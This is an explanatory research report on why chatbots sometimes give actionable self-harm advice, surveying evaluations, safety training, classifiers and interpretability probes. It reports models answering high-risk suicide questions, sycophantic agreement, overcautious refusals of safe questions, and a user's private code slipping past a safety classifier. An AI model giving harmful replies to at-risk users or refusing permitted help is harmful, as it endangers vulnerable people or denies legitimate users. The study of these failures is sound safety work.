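# Why language models give specific harmful advice in self-harm contexts: candidate mechanisms and the limits of current explanations

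## What the failure is and which parts of a chatbot could cause it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to decline requests for dangerous information and to respond with care to people in distress. The models usually do so, but occasionally a person who has shown signs of suicidal thoughts gets a reply containing something they could act on, sometimes from the same model that offered support an hour earlier. OpenAI acknowledged one version of this failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, after many more messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, call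 Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or look up a local line in the worldwide Find a Helpline directory.

In this report, a self-harm context is a conversation in which the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, or in which a reply could help someone hurt themselves. Specific harmful advice is information or encouragement concrete enough that a person could act on it to hurt themselves. This excludes replies that are merely cold, clumsy or mistaken.

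Such conversations are common because people use general-purpose chatbots for support that nobody designed them to give. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) cite data that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for this kind of help. They point out that these products have neither clinical validation nor shared standards.

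### What people send, and how replies go wrong

The right reply depends on the type of message. In a disclosure, the user tells the model about distress or suicidal thoughts without asking for anything dangerous. In a direct request, the user asks for information that could help someone hurt themselves. In a task request, the user asks for a piece of work related to self-harm, such as a story or a letter.

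Real conversations can mix disclosures with task requests. Someone may disclose distress and ask for something in the same message, or disclose it early in the evening and make the request hours later. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divides its own test messages into clearly concerning ones, benign ones (such as questions about suicide prevention research) and an ambiguous group that includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Most task requests would fall into the ambiguous group, since a novelist, a bereaved relative and a person at risk can all ask for much the same text. Clinicians also have trouble telling who is at risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, risk can rise and fall within a single conversation, and its strongest predictor is past behaviour, which most chatbots have no record of.

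Replies can fail by supplying information, by encouraging the act, or by withdrawing from the person. Supplying and encouraging both produce specific harmful advice, and people often treat them as one problem. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models, which score text for harmful content, puts instructions and encouragement to perform the act under one label. Separating them helps explain the failure, because a model can only supply information that it has learned or that the conversation contains, but it needs no special knowledge to encourage someone. A reply that agrees with someone's hopelessness, or treats a plan as reasonable, may do harm even if it contains no dangerous facts. One suspected source of such replies is sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Skilled clinicians, by contrast, validate a patient's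 pain and also gently challenge the distorted thinking that comes with it.

Withdrawal is harder to see, because it can look like caution. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to disclosures into five groups: nonresponsive, explicit refusal, deferral, generic non-engagement and engaged. They counted a helpline referral or a disclaimer about what an AI can do as deferral only when it replaced a substantive response. If it came alongside one, they counted the reply as engaged.

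A refusal (a reply that declines to give what the user asked for, or to engage with what they said) suits a direct request for dangerous information. Withholding the information prevents the harm it could cause, and someone who asked out of curiosity loses little. In a disclosure, the user has not asked for dangerous information, so a refusal only ends the exchange. Goel and colleagues note that, according to suicide-prevention guidance, responders should acknowledge distress, stay engaged and connect the person with support. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a moment of crisis may itself be a harm. A phone number is also not a safety plan, which in clinical use is a document that clinician and patient write together. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make a suicide attempt harder to carry out.

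A reply that engages with the person can still be unsafe if it overlooks their distress, gives wrong information or affirms a harmful belief, so Goel and colleagues scored refusal and the riskiness of the reply separately. When a message contains both a disclosure and a request for instructions, they suggest firmly declining to give the instructions while still responding to the person's distress. Anthropic describes a similar aim in an account of how it builds safeguards. It works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on more nuanced replies so that Claude does not simply refuse to engage.

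These two goals conflict, though. Training a model to back away from anything touching on suicide will probably reduce specific harmful advice but make the model withdraw more often, while rewarding warmth and engagement risks the opposite. Anyone proposing a cause therefore has to specify which failure it explains.

### How developers build a chatbot, and where each part can fail

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next piece of it. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A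 model at this stage has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone answering them carefully.

Pretraining gives a model the raw material for the failure. Text on the scale developers need includes medical references, news reports and forum posts by people in despair, and a model that predicts such text well has absorbed some of what is in it. Developers can filter the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, mentions an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a proxy for biological-weapons expertise. Filtering looks less promising for self-harm, since much of the relevant knowledge is also ordinary knowledge about medicines, injuries and household safety. Removing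 facts would also do little to stop a model from encouraging self-harm.

**Safety training** is the part of later training that teaches a model to withhold dangerous help and respond with care. It uses the general tools of what the field calls post-training, and Lambert describes three of them:

- In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations how to follow a request and format an answer.
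- In preference tuning, people compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. It has no obvious equivalent for a conversation with someone in crisis.

Anthropic defines an appropriate answer from Claude in these conversations using human preference data and data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. For GPT-5 it added safe completions, a method that trains the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, for example by giving a partial or high-level answer.

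This training can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the examples may not resemble the conversation that later occurs, so a model could learn to handle a direct request in a first message but do worse on an indirect one in the fiftieth. Second, the reward may favour the wrong thing, because a reward model only approximates good judgment. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that reward models built on human feedback favour agreeable replies.

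**The system prompt** is a block of instructions that the developer places before the start of every conversation. Anthropic's includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. A developer can change the prompt in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes longer, but the prompt is only more text for the model to condition on, and nothing guarantees that the reply will follow it. It is also part of the product rather than the model, so another company that builds an app on the same model may write a quite different prompt or leave out the guidance. Anthropic runs its self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the scores describe slightly different behavior from what users of Claude's own app see.

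**Safety classifiers** are separate models that scan messages or replies for risk. Their effect depends on the product. Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner that directs the user to human support but leaves the reply unchanged, while OpenAI's classifiers can block a reply in ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was.

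With the models that OpenAI offers to outside developers, much depends on the surrounding software. The models return separate scores between 0 and 1 for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, for statements of intent, and for instructions or encouragement to act. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, partly because a safe refusal can trigger a flag by discussing self-harm. It also notes that when an app displays a reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, by which time the user may have read it.

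These classifiers also score unevenly across categories. In an information sheet for developers, OpenAI reports text scores of 0.826 for stated intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, the category closest to specific harmful advice. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so part of the gap may come from the make-up of the test set.

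A harmful reply reaches a user only if the model generates it and every classifier that could have blocked it lets it through. The model may have failed to detect the risk, or detected it and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, but the reply looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Reading and changing a model's internal numbers

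A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for every piece of text, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands, that it passes on. The individual numbers rarely mean anything. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which some property increases or decreases. For example, they have found a direction for refusing.

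A toy model with only two numbers per activation is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that activations for dangerous requests average (4, 5) and activations for harmless requests average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8). Now a new message arrives with the activation h = (2, 1). To see how far it lies along the direction, multiply the matching numbers and add:

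h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

This is the projection of h onto d. The average projection is 6.4 for dangerous requests and 1.4 for harmless ones, so the new message is close to the harmless average. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Here the probe could just be a cut-off halfway between the averages, at 3.9, and it would label the new message harmless.

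Ablation removes a direction from the activation, by subtracting the projection times d:

h − 2.0 × d = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The projection of the result is zero, so the rest of the model's computation runs without that component. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. Adding 3 × d to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5.0, which puts the harmless message on the dangerous side of the cut-off. In both cases the researcher runs the rest of the model from the altered activation and checks whether its reply changes.

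All of this requires knowing in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. In the toy model, that dictionary might include (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) among others, and the autoencoder would rewrite (2, 1) as twice the first entry plus once the second, using no other entries. In real models, the dictionaries can contain millions of latents, and researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them. Many latents, but not all, are interpretable, and a label that fits the examples is still a guess about what the latent does.

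The same caution applies to probes. If a probe separates messages from people at risk from other messages with 95 per cent accuracy, that shows the information can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it when it writes a reply. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, that later layers may never use what the probe found, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can do well by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

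Researchers test such a hypothesis by intervening on the model. If ablating a direction changes the reply, and ablating a random direction of matched size does not, then the first direction had some causal influence on the output. Goel and colleagues used controls of this kind. A null result is harder to interpret because the model may carry the same information by another route. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can disturb several properties at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one set of texts may not work on another. Steering shows that pushing along a direction can change what a model writes, but not that the direction produced a particular reply to a particular person.

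## How often it happens and in what form

There is no reliable public estimate of how often chatbots give specific harmful advice in real conversations. Outside researchers mostly test models with prompts they wrote themselves or with simulated users, and they report failure rates from almost zero to more than half of replies, sometimes for the same model. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as a failure. A single rate is less useful for explaining the problem than knowing which messages lead to bad replies, which models give them, and what those replies look like.

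Even a very low failure rate would matter because there are so many conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of roughly 1.2 million people a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation a week, a failure in one conversation in ten thousand would affect about 120 people a week.

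### Thirty questions graded by clinicians

McBain and colleagues (2025) ran an early test that later researchers have repeated on newer models. They compiled 30 questions about suicide, ranging from policy and statistics to the process of suicide attempts and requests for therapeutic guidance. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions, study finds*, 13 mental health clinicians rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to facilitate self-harm. The average rating placed each question in one of five categories, from very low to very high risk.

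The researchers asked three chatbots every question 100 times each. The repetition matters because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

The three models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their developers have since replaced all of them several times, so the results are dated, but the pattern is still informative. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that the 9,000 replies matched the clinicians' ratings well at both ends of the scale. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones.

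The chatbots had trouble with the questions in between. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 per cent of the time, supplying information it should have withheld. The chatbots also hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help, even where an answer might have been useful.

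The study measured whether the chatbot gave what the user asked for, so readers have to infer harm from the clinicians' rating of the question. A direct answer is not always specific harmful advice; for example, someone who asks for national suicide statistics should get them.

The review found a similar pattern in work on risk assessment, where the chatbot rates a case instead of replying to a person. Lauderdale and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health care providers on cases involving veterans. The chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran.

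### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated four published tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and Ash did best wherever the tests showed a difference between the models. The team tested OpenAI's models through the developer API, generally with no system prompt, and ran Ash without its safety classifier, so the scores describe the models rather than the finished products.

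The first test reused McBain's 30 questions, with each again asked 100 times. A language model judged whether each reply was direct, and the table gives the percentage that were.

| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 61.9 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 18.3 |
| High | 33.6 | 78.8 | 56.2 | 0 |
| Very high | 0 | 13.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

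On low-risk questions, which the table omits, the three OpenAI models averaged between 89 and 93 per cent and Ash 26.6 per cent.

GPT-5 answered less often as the risk rose, which is what a clinician would want. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, and at almost exactly the rate of the much older ChatGPT model in McBain's study. Of the six very-high-risk questions, it answered one directly 81 times out of 100 and almost never answered the other five directly, which produced the 13.7 per cent average in the bottom row. A category average can hide frequent direct answers to a single question.

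Ash's low numbers are clearly good only in the bottom two rows. Stamatis and colleagues say Ash matched its directness to the risk better than the other models did, but it directly answered only about 5 per cent of the questions that clinicians considered safest. That looks more like a general tendency not to answer questions about suicide than fine calibration. A company might reasonably want this from a mental health product, but a general-purpose chatbot that did the same would turn away students, worried relatives and people asking how to get help.

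The second test comes closer to measuring specific harmful advice. It uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign organisation, with ten each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance use. A model judge classified each reply as harmful or not. On the self-harm and suicide prompts, the rate of harmful replies was 12 per cent for GPT-5, 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.4 per cent for Ash. Across the three GPT models, in the same order, the rate also rose and then partly fell for eating disorders (18, 58 and 54 per cent) and substance use (31, 54 and 45 per cent).

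The researchers then sent a second message that added context to the request. GPT-5's rate for self-harm and suicide barely changed, at 13 per cent. GPT-5.1's rose to 54 per cent, and GPT-5.2's fell slightly to 23 per cent. Ash's rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent, which removed much of its advantage over GPT-5.

The judge also recorded whether a reply encouraged the user to continue the conversation, such as by suggesting a follow-up. In the first round on self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 did so in 20 per cent of replies, GPT-5.1 in 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 was less likely than GPT-5.1 to give a harmful reply but about twice as likely to encourage the user to continue.

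These rates rest on only ten prompts per topic. If one prompt goes from never getting harmful answers to always getting them, the rate rises by ten percentage points, so three or four prompts could account for the whole rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Repeating each prompt 100 times gives a precise rate for that prompt, but it doesn't show how well the ten represent everything people ask. The difference between the versions is probably real, though, because the high-risk questions in the first test show the same rise and partial fall with different wording and a different scoring rule.

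The paper's abstract combines two different measures when it gives 29.0 to 54.4 per cent as the rate at which general-purpose models produced harmful content about suicide and self-injury. The lower figure is GPT-5.2's rate of harmful replies. The upper figure is the share of GPT-5's replies that were direct answers, across all 30 of McBain's questions, including the harmless ones.

The same OpenAI models rarely failed the remaining two tests. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, all the models responded appropriately in nearly 100 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4 earlier. The other test came from Schoene and Canca (2025), who had found that models gave detailed and personalised content after a user had stated an intent to self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues reran one self-harm scenario and one suicide scenario from that work, and the GPT-5 models and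 Ash responded safely almost every time.

Part of this improvement may be limited to these two tests, since both were already public and developers can train against published failures. The results still show that GPT-5.1 almost always refused a plainly dangerous request but gave harmful replies to 44 per cent of a different set of prompts on the same subject.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

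Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to share their transcripts. Half came from September 2025 and half from December. In the deployed version of Ash, a safety classifier scans the user's messages and can show a banner with crisis resources. The researchers wanted to know how often both the classifier and the model missed someone at risk.

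A model judge read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rule for flagging | at least 1 of 4 readings | at least 3 of 4 readings |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
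| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts, and the authors describe them as edge cases. In one, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no hotline. In another, it talked the user down from self-harm without mentioning resources that the user had received a week earlier.

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. Other denominators are just as defensible. Three out of 20,000 is 0.015 per cent, while three out of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed is almost 4 per cent. The last figure is the best guide to how the model performs when the classifier does not detect a case. The classifier's own failure rate was higher, at about 15 per cent (80 of 536 cases) if all 456 of its detections were genuine. One user had explained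 a private code for different levels of risk, and when later messages contained only the code, the model interpreted it correctly but the classifier did not.

However, the audit counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources from either source, so a reply with a hotline number at the top and something dangerous underneath would pass. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text can mislead. The audit is good evidence that Ash usually detects when a user is at risk, but it doesn't give a rate of harmful advice for Ash, let alone for ChatGPT, where signs of risk may appear halfway through a short story or a homework question.

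### Newer models and the shift towards task requests

The largest independent study so far, *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (August 2026), follows whole conversations instead of single replies. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, created 157 simulated users, each a language model playing someone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them difficult edge cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026.

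Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with a group of more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the work.

Among the newer models, Transluce found almost no instances of endorsing or facilitating suicide, and it found much more effort to connect users with human support. The change on delusions and mania gives a sense of its size. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced them in 69 to 82 per cent of conversations, compared with roughly 2 to 36 per cent for the newest models. Transluce could only test the older models through the API, so these figures may not match what people who used them in an app experienced. (Later sections return to the difference between apps and direct access.)

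The remaining failures tend to start with a task request. Transluce found that many of the concerning behaviours arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still write fiction when the details suggest that the story is about the user's own suicide. The few remaining cases of practical help in preparing for death mostly involve similar requests, such as help with farewell notes.

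Transluce reasonably treats such fiction as a grey area, since a model that refused to help everyone writing about suicide would fail many of them. But Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that most models were too willing to help even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". Poor detection is a hypothesis about why the models help, and transcripts alone cannot confirm it.

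According to Axios, the study also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the story or practical help the user asked for. This is still an improvement on older systems, which more often produced the harmful part alone. But these mixed replies don't fit easily with a simple account in which the model either notices the risk and behaves safely or misses it and doesn't, because some part of the process that wrote the reply was sensitive to the danger and the reply still included harmful content.

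Mpathic, which builds clinician-led tests of AI systems, found a related weakness in a smaller test. It ran six major models through 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Models also did better on clear cases in McBain's test, but its questions varied in how dangerous an answer would be, while Mpathic's role plays varied in how openly the user expressed the risk.

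### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's best-known figure on this subject is a percentage reduction, not a rate. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. If 10 per cent of replies had fallen short before the update, 2 to 3.5 per cent would do so afterwards; if 1 per cent had, 0.2 to 0.35 per cent would. Falling short also covers much more than specific harmful advice, since it can include missing signs of distress or failing to guide someone towards support.

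This improvement and the jump in harmful replies from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI used its own standard to judge how ChatGPT responded to people in distress, while Stamatis and colleagues sent a fixed set of prompts to a model without a system prompt. Training that makes a model kinder and more alert when someone discloses distress doesn't necessarily make it better at declining a direct request.

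OpenAI has since widened its tests. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark, made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, is meant to cover everyday conversations too, such as those about stress or supporting someone else. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have also changed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, includes MentalHealthBench as well.

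Comparisons between companies would still be unreliable because each developer writes its own test messages and decides what counts as an appropriate reply. A higher score may only mean an easier test. Anthropic at least groups ambiguous messages separately, which suits the pattern that outsiders have found, because a single average would hide a weakness on those messages. Independent results also lag behind, since the newest models Transluce covers date from July 2026 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November.

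### What simulated users and model judges can show

Simulating users avoids exposing people in crisis to bad replies, and it lets researchers test dozens of models on the same users, which is impossible with real people. A difference between two models tested on the same 157 simulated users is therefore more trustworthy than either model's absolute rate, which depends on who the simulated users are. Transluce chose many of them because they were hard cases.

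Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Stamatis and colleagues cite work showing that they can be too agreeable, even when one of the most capable models plays them. A simulated user who accepts the first suggestion to call a hotline will never test how a model responds to a fourth or fifth attempt to change its mind. To make its users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised patterns from real conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied without sharing the conversations themselves. This should help with typical behaviour but may help less with the unusual conversations where rare failures happen.

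Then there is the question of how much an absence of failures proves. Spread evenly, 50,000 conversations come to about 650 per model variant. Suppose a variant never once encourages suicide in 650 independent conversations. The highest true rate p that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^650 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0046, or about one conversation in 217. So a clean result for one model rules out a common failure but not one that happens once in a thousand conversations with users like these. Pooling the variants lowers the limit, but only if they all fail at similar rates.

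Model judges make studies of this size affordable, but they also make mistakes. In the Ash audit in September, when one positive reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation, psychologists found no sign of suicide or self-injury in 231 of the 276 they reviewed. Under December's stricter rule, they rejected 33 of 68. These were the hardest conversations, since the classifier had already removed the ones it recognised, but the results still show how much a count can depend on the judge's threshold. A judge can also miss the same indirect hint as the model it is grading, in which case it records the failure as a safe reply.

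Researchers usually check a judge's ratings against those of clinicians, who don't fully agree with one another. Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk, against clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

Some of that disagreement may be about values. *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (Myers) describes research that found three clinical outlooks among experts, one that puts safety first, one that puts engagement first, and one organised around the patient's culture. The researchers argue that these outlooks are incompatible and that averaging them is a mistake. A safety-first clinician and an engagement-first one could score the same refusal in opposite ways, and the average of their scores would match neither view. This kind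 of disagreement matters most for replies to disclosures and for fiction, and should matter much less for replies that give someone dangerous instructions.

### Regularities that an explanation must fit

- Models handle the clearest cases well and do worse in the middle, where an answer is moderately risky or the user's distress is indirect.
- The same model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, and a single question can be an exception to otherwise reliable behaviour.
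- Newer versions are not always safer. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on two different tests, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss.
- Open encouragement of suicide has become rare in recent models, while help with task requests has persisted.
- Supportive and harmful content can appear together in one reply.
- Chatbots also withhold help that would be safe to give, so an explanation that only covers excessive compliance is incomplete.
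- Failures become more likely as a conversation goes on, which a later section takes up.

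## Failing to recognise the danger

The simplest explanation for specific harmful advice is that the model doesn't infer that the user is at risk. It answers as it would answer anyone else, and its safety training has no effect because nothing in its processing marks the conversation as dangerous. If this is right, better detection would fix much of the problem.

### Four steps that can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a cover letter and mentions in passing that they no longer see the point of any of it. They move on to a recipe and some help with a form. An hour later they ask a short factual question that many people ask for ordinary reasons, and that is only worrying because of the earlier remark. To respond safely, the model has to do four things:

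1. Notice the remark. It is half a sentence in a message about something else, and it doesn't mention suicide.
2. Read it as distress about the user's own life. The same words could be a joke, a song lyric or ordinary irritation with job applications.
3. Keep it in view while the conversation moves to other subjects.
4. Connect it to the factual question, which looks harmless alone.

If any step fails, the model answers helpfully, as it would an ordinary question. Even systems built only for detection can fail at the first step. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that classifiers trained to spot suicidal thoughts may rely too heavily on themes common in their training data, such as hopelessness, and underreact to rarer ones, such as immigration.

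### What probes find in small models

Researchers can partly check the first two steps by looking inside a model. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) fed social media posts, half of them labelled as self-harm, to four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The posts came from two datasets, 400 from X-Sensitive and 600 from SH-Detection. At every layer, they trained a probe on the activation at the end of each post.

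They scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen self-harm post a higher score than a randomly chosen control post. If two self-harm posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.6 and 0.1, the self-harm post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

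The table shows the AUC at each model's best layer. The last column is explained below.

| Model | AUC, X-Sensitive | AUC, SH-Detection | Cohen's d, SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

So even very small models carry a good deal of information about whether a post concerns self-harm. For comparison, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* reports that clinicians predicted which patients would attempt suicide within 90 days with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77, although predicting behaviour is much harder than labelling a post.

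A detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes when few users are at risk. Suppose 15 of 10,000 users are at risk, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs in a given week. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else would find 13 or 14 of them, along with almost 1,000 other people. With that many false alarms, a chatbot that treated every flag as a crisis would be very frustrating to use.

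The probes' errors on X-Sensitive are more informative about the hypothesis than their scores. Most of the posts they missed used figurative language, discussed legal cases or news, or referred to pop culture. The false alarms were mainly mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The probes seem to rely on a signal that partly tracks the topic of self-harm rather than the writer's distress. A model relying on that signal would go wrong at the second step above.

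Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also conclude that self-harm information crystallises in the last 3 to 7 per cent of a model's layers. The best probe was always at the last layer or the one before it, but their other analysis suggests that much of the information is present well before those layers.

That analysis took the average difference between self-harm and control activations as a direction, then measured how far apart the two groups' projections lay. Cohen's d is the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In Llama 3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 and was 2.08 at layer 27, where the probe did best. If the projections are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, d converts to an AUC through the normal distribution function Φ:

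AUC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(2.20 / 1.41) ≈ 0.94

By this estimate, a single direction halfway through the model separates the posts almost as well as the best full probe, at 0.97. The estimate is probably slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have scored the direction on the same posts they used to compute it.

The information may change form with depth. Directions from the first and last thirds of each network were nearly perpendicular, so a monitor built on an early layer would not work on a late one. In Gemma-3-4B, the high AUC and low d suggest that the signal is spread over many dimensions, so ablating one direction might leave most of it intact.

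The study didn't use ablation or steering, so it can't show whether any of these models use the information when they write a reply. The models also read isolated posts, so the study didn't test whether they keep track of earlier remarks in a conversation.

### Keeping scattered cues in view

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested memory for cues more directly. They scripted an everyday conversation of 21 user messages and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep or loss of appetite. They put all five signs in the last message of one version and spread them through the other, one in every fifth message, ending with the last. Both versions were the same length, so length alone can't explain a difference between them.

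Community mental health support workers set the standard for an adequate reply, and they barely lowered it when the cues were scattered. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59 per cent of conversations when the cues were together and in 3 per cent when they were scattered. The rate fell from 41 to 3 per cent for Grok 4.3, from 39 to 6 for DeepSeek V4, and from 26 to 4 for Llama 4 Maverick. The declines were smaller for Claude Opus 5, from 97 to 87 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5, from 68 to 59.

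For Grok 4.3 this looks like a failure to recognise distress, because the share of its replies that did not acknowledge distress rose from 1 to 57 per cent. GPT-5.5's results are harder to interpret. It still suggested some form of support in 71 per cent of the scattered conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. It may have reacted only to the cue in the final message, or it may have recognised the whole pattern but prioritised the task. Peart and colleagues raise the second possibility, pointing to differences in how developers tell models to weigh a user's wellbeing against an explicit request. They measured whether models offered support, but not whether the models gave dangerous information.

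Sometimes the evidence has simply not arrived yet. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test on Chinese group chats, models recognised the highest-risk cases poorly until they had seen most of the conversation. (Detection may also worsen as conversations get longer, which a later section covers.)

### Questions that look like requests for information

Specific harmful advice is most likely at the final step, connecting a risk to a neutral-sounding question. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. A model sorted the messages into six crisis categories, including suicidal ideation and self-harm, and marked the remaining 60 per cent as no crisis.

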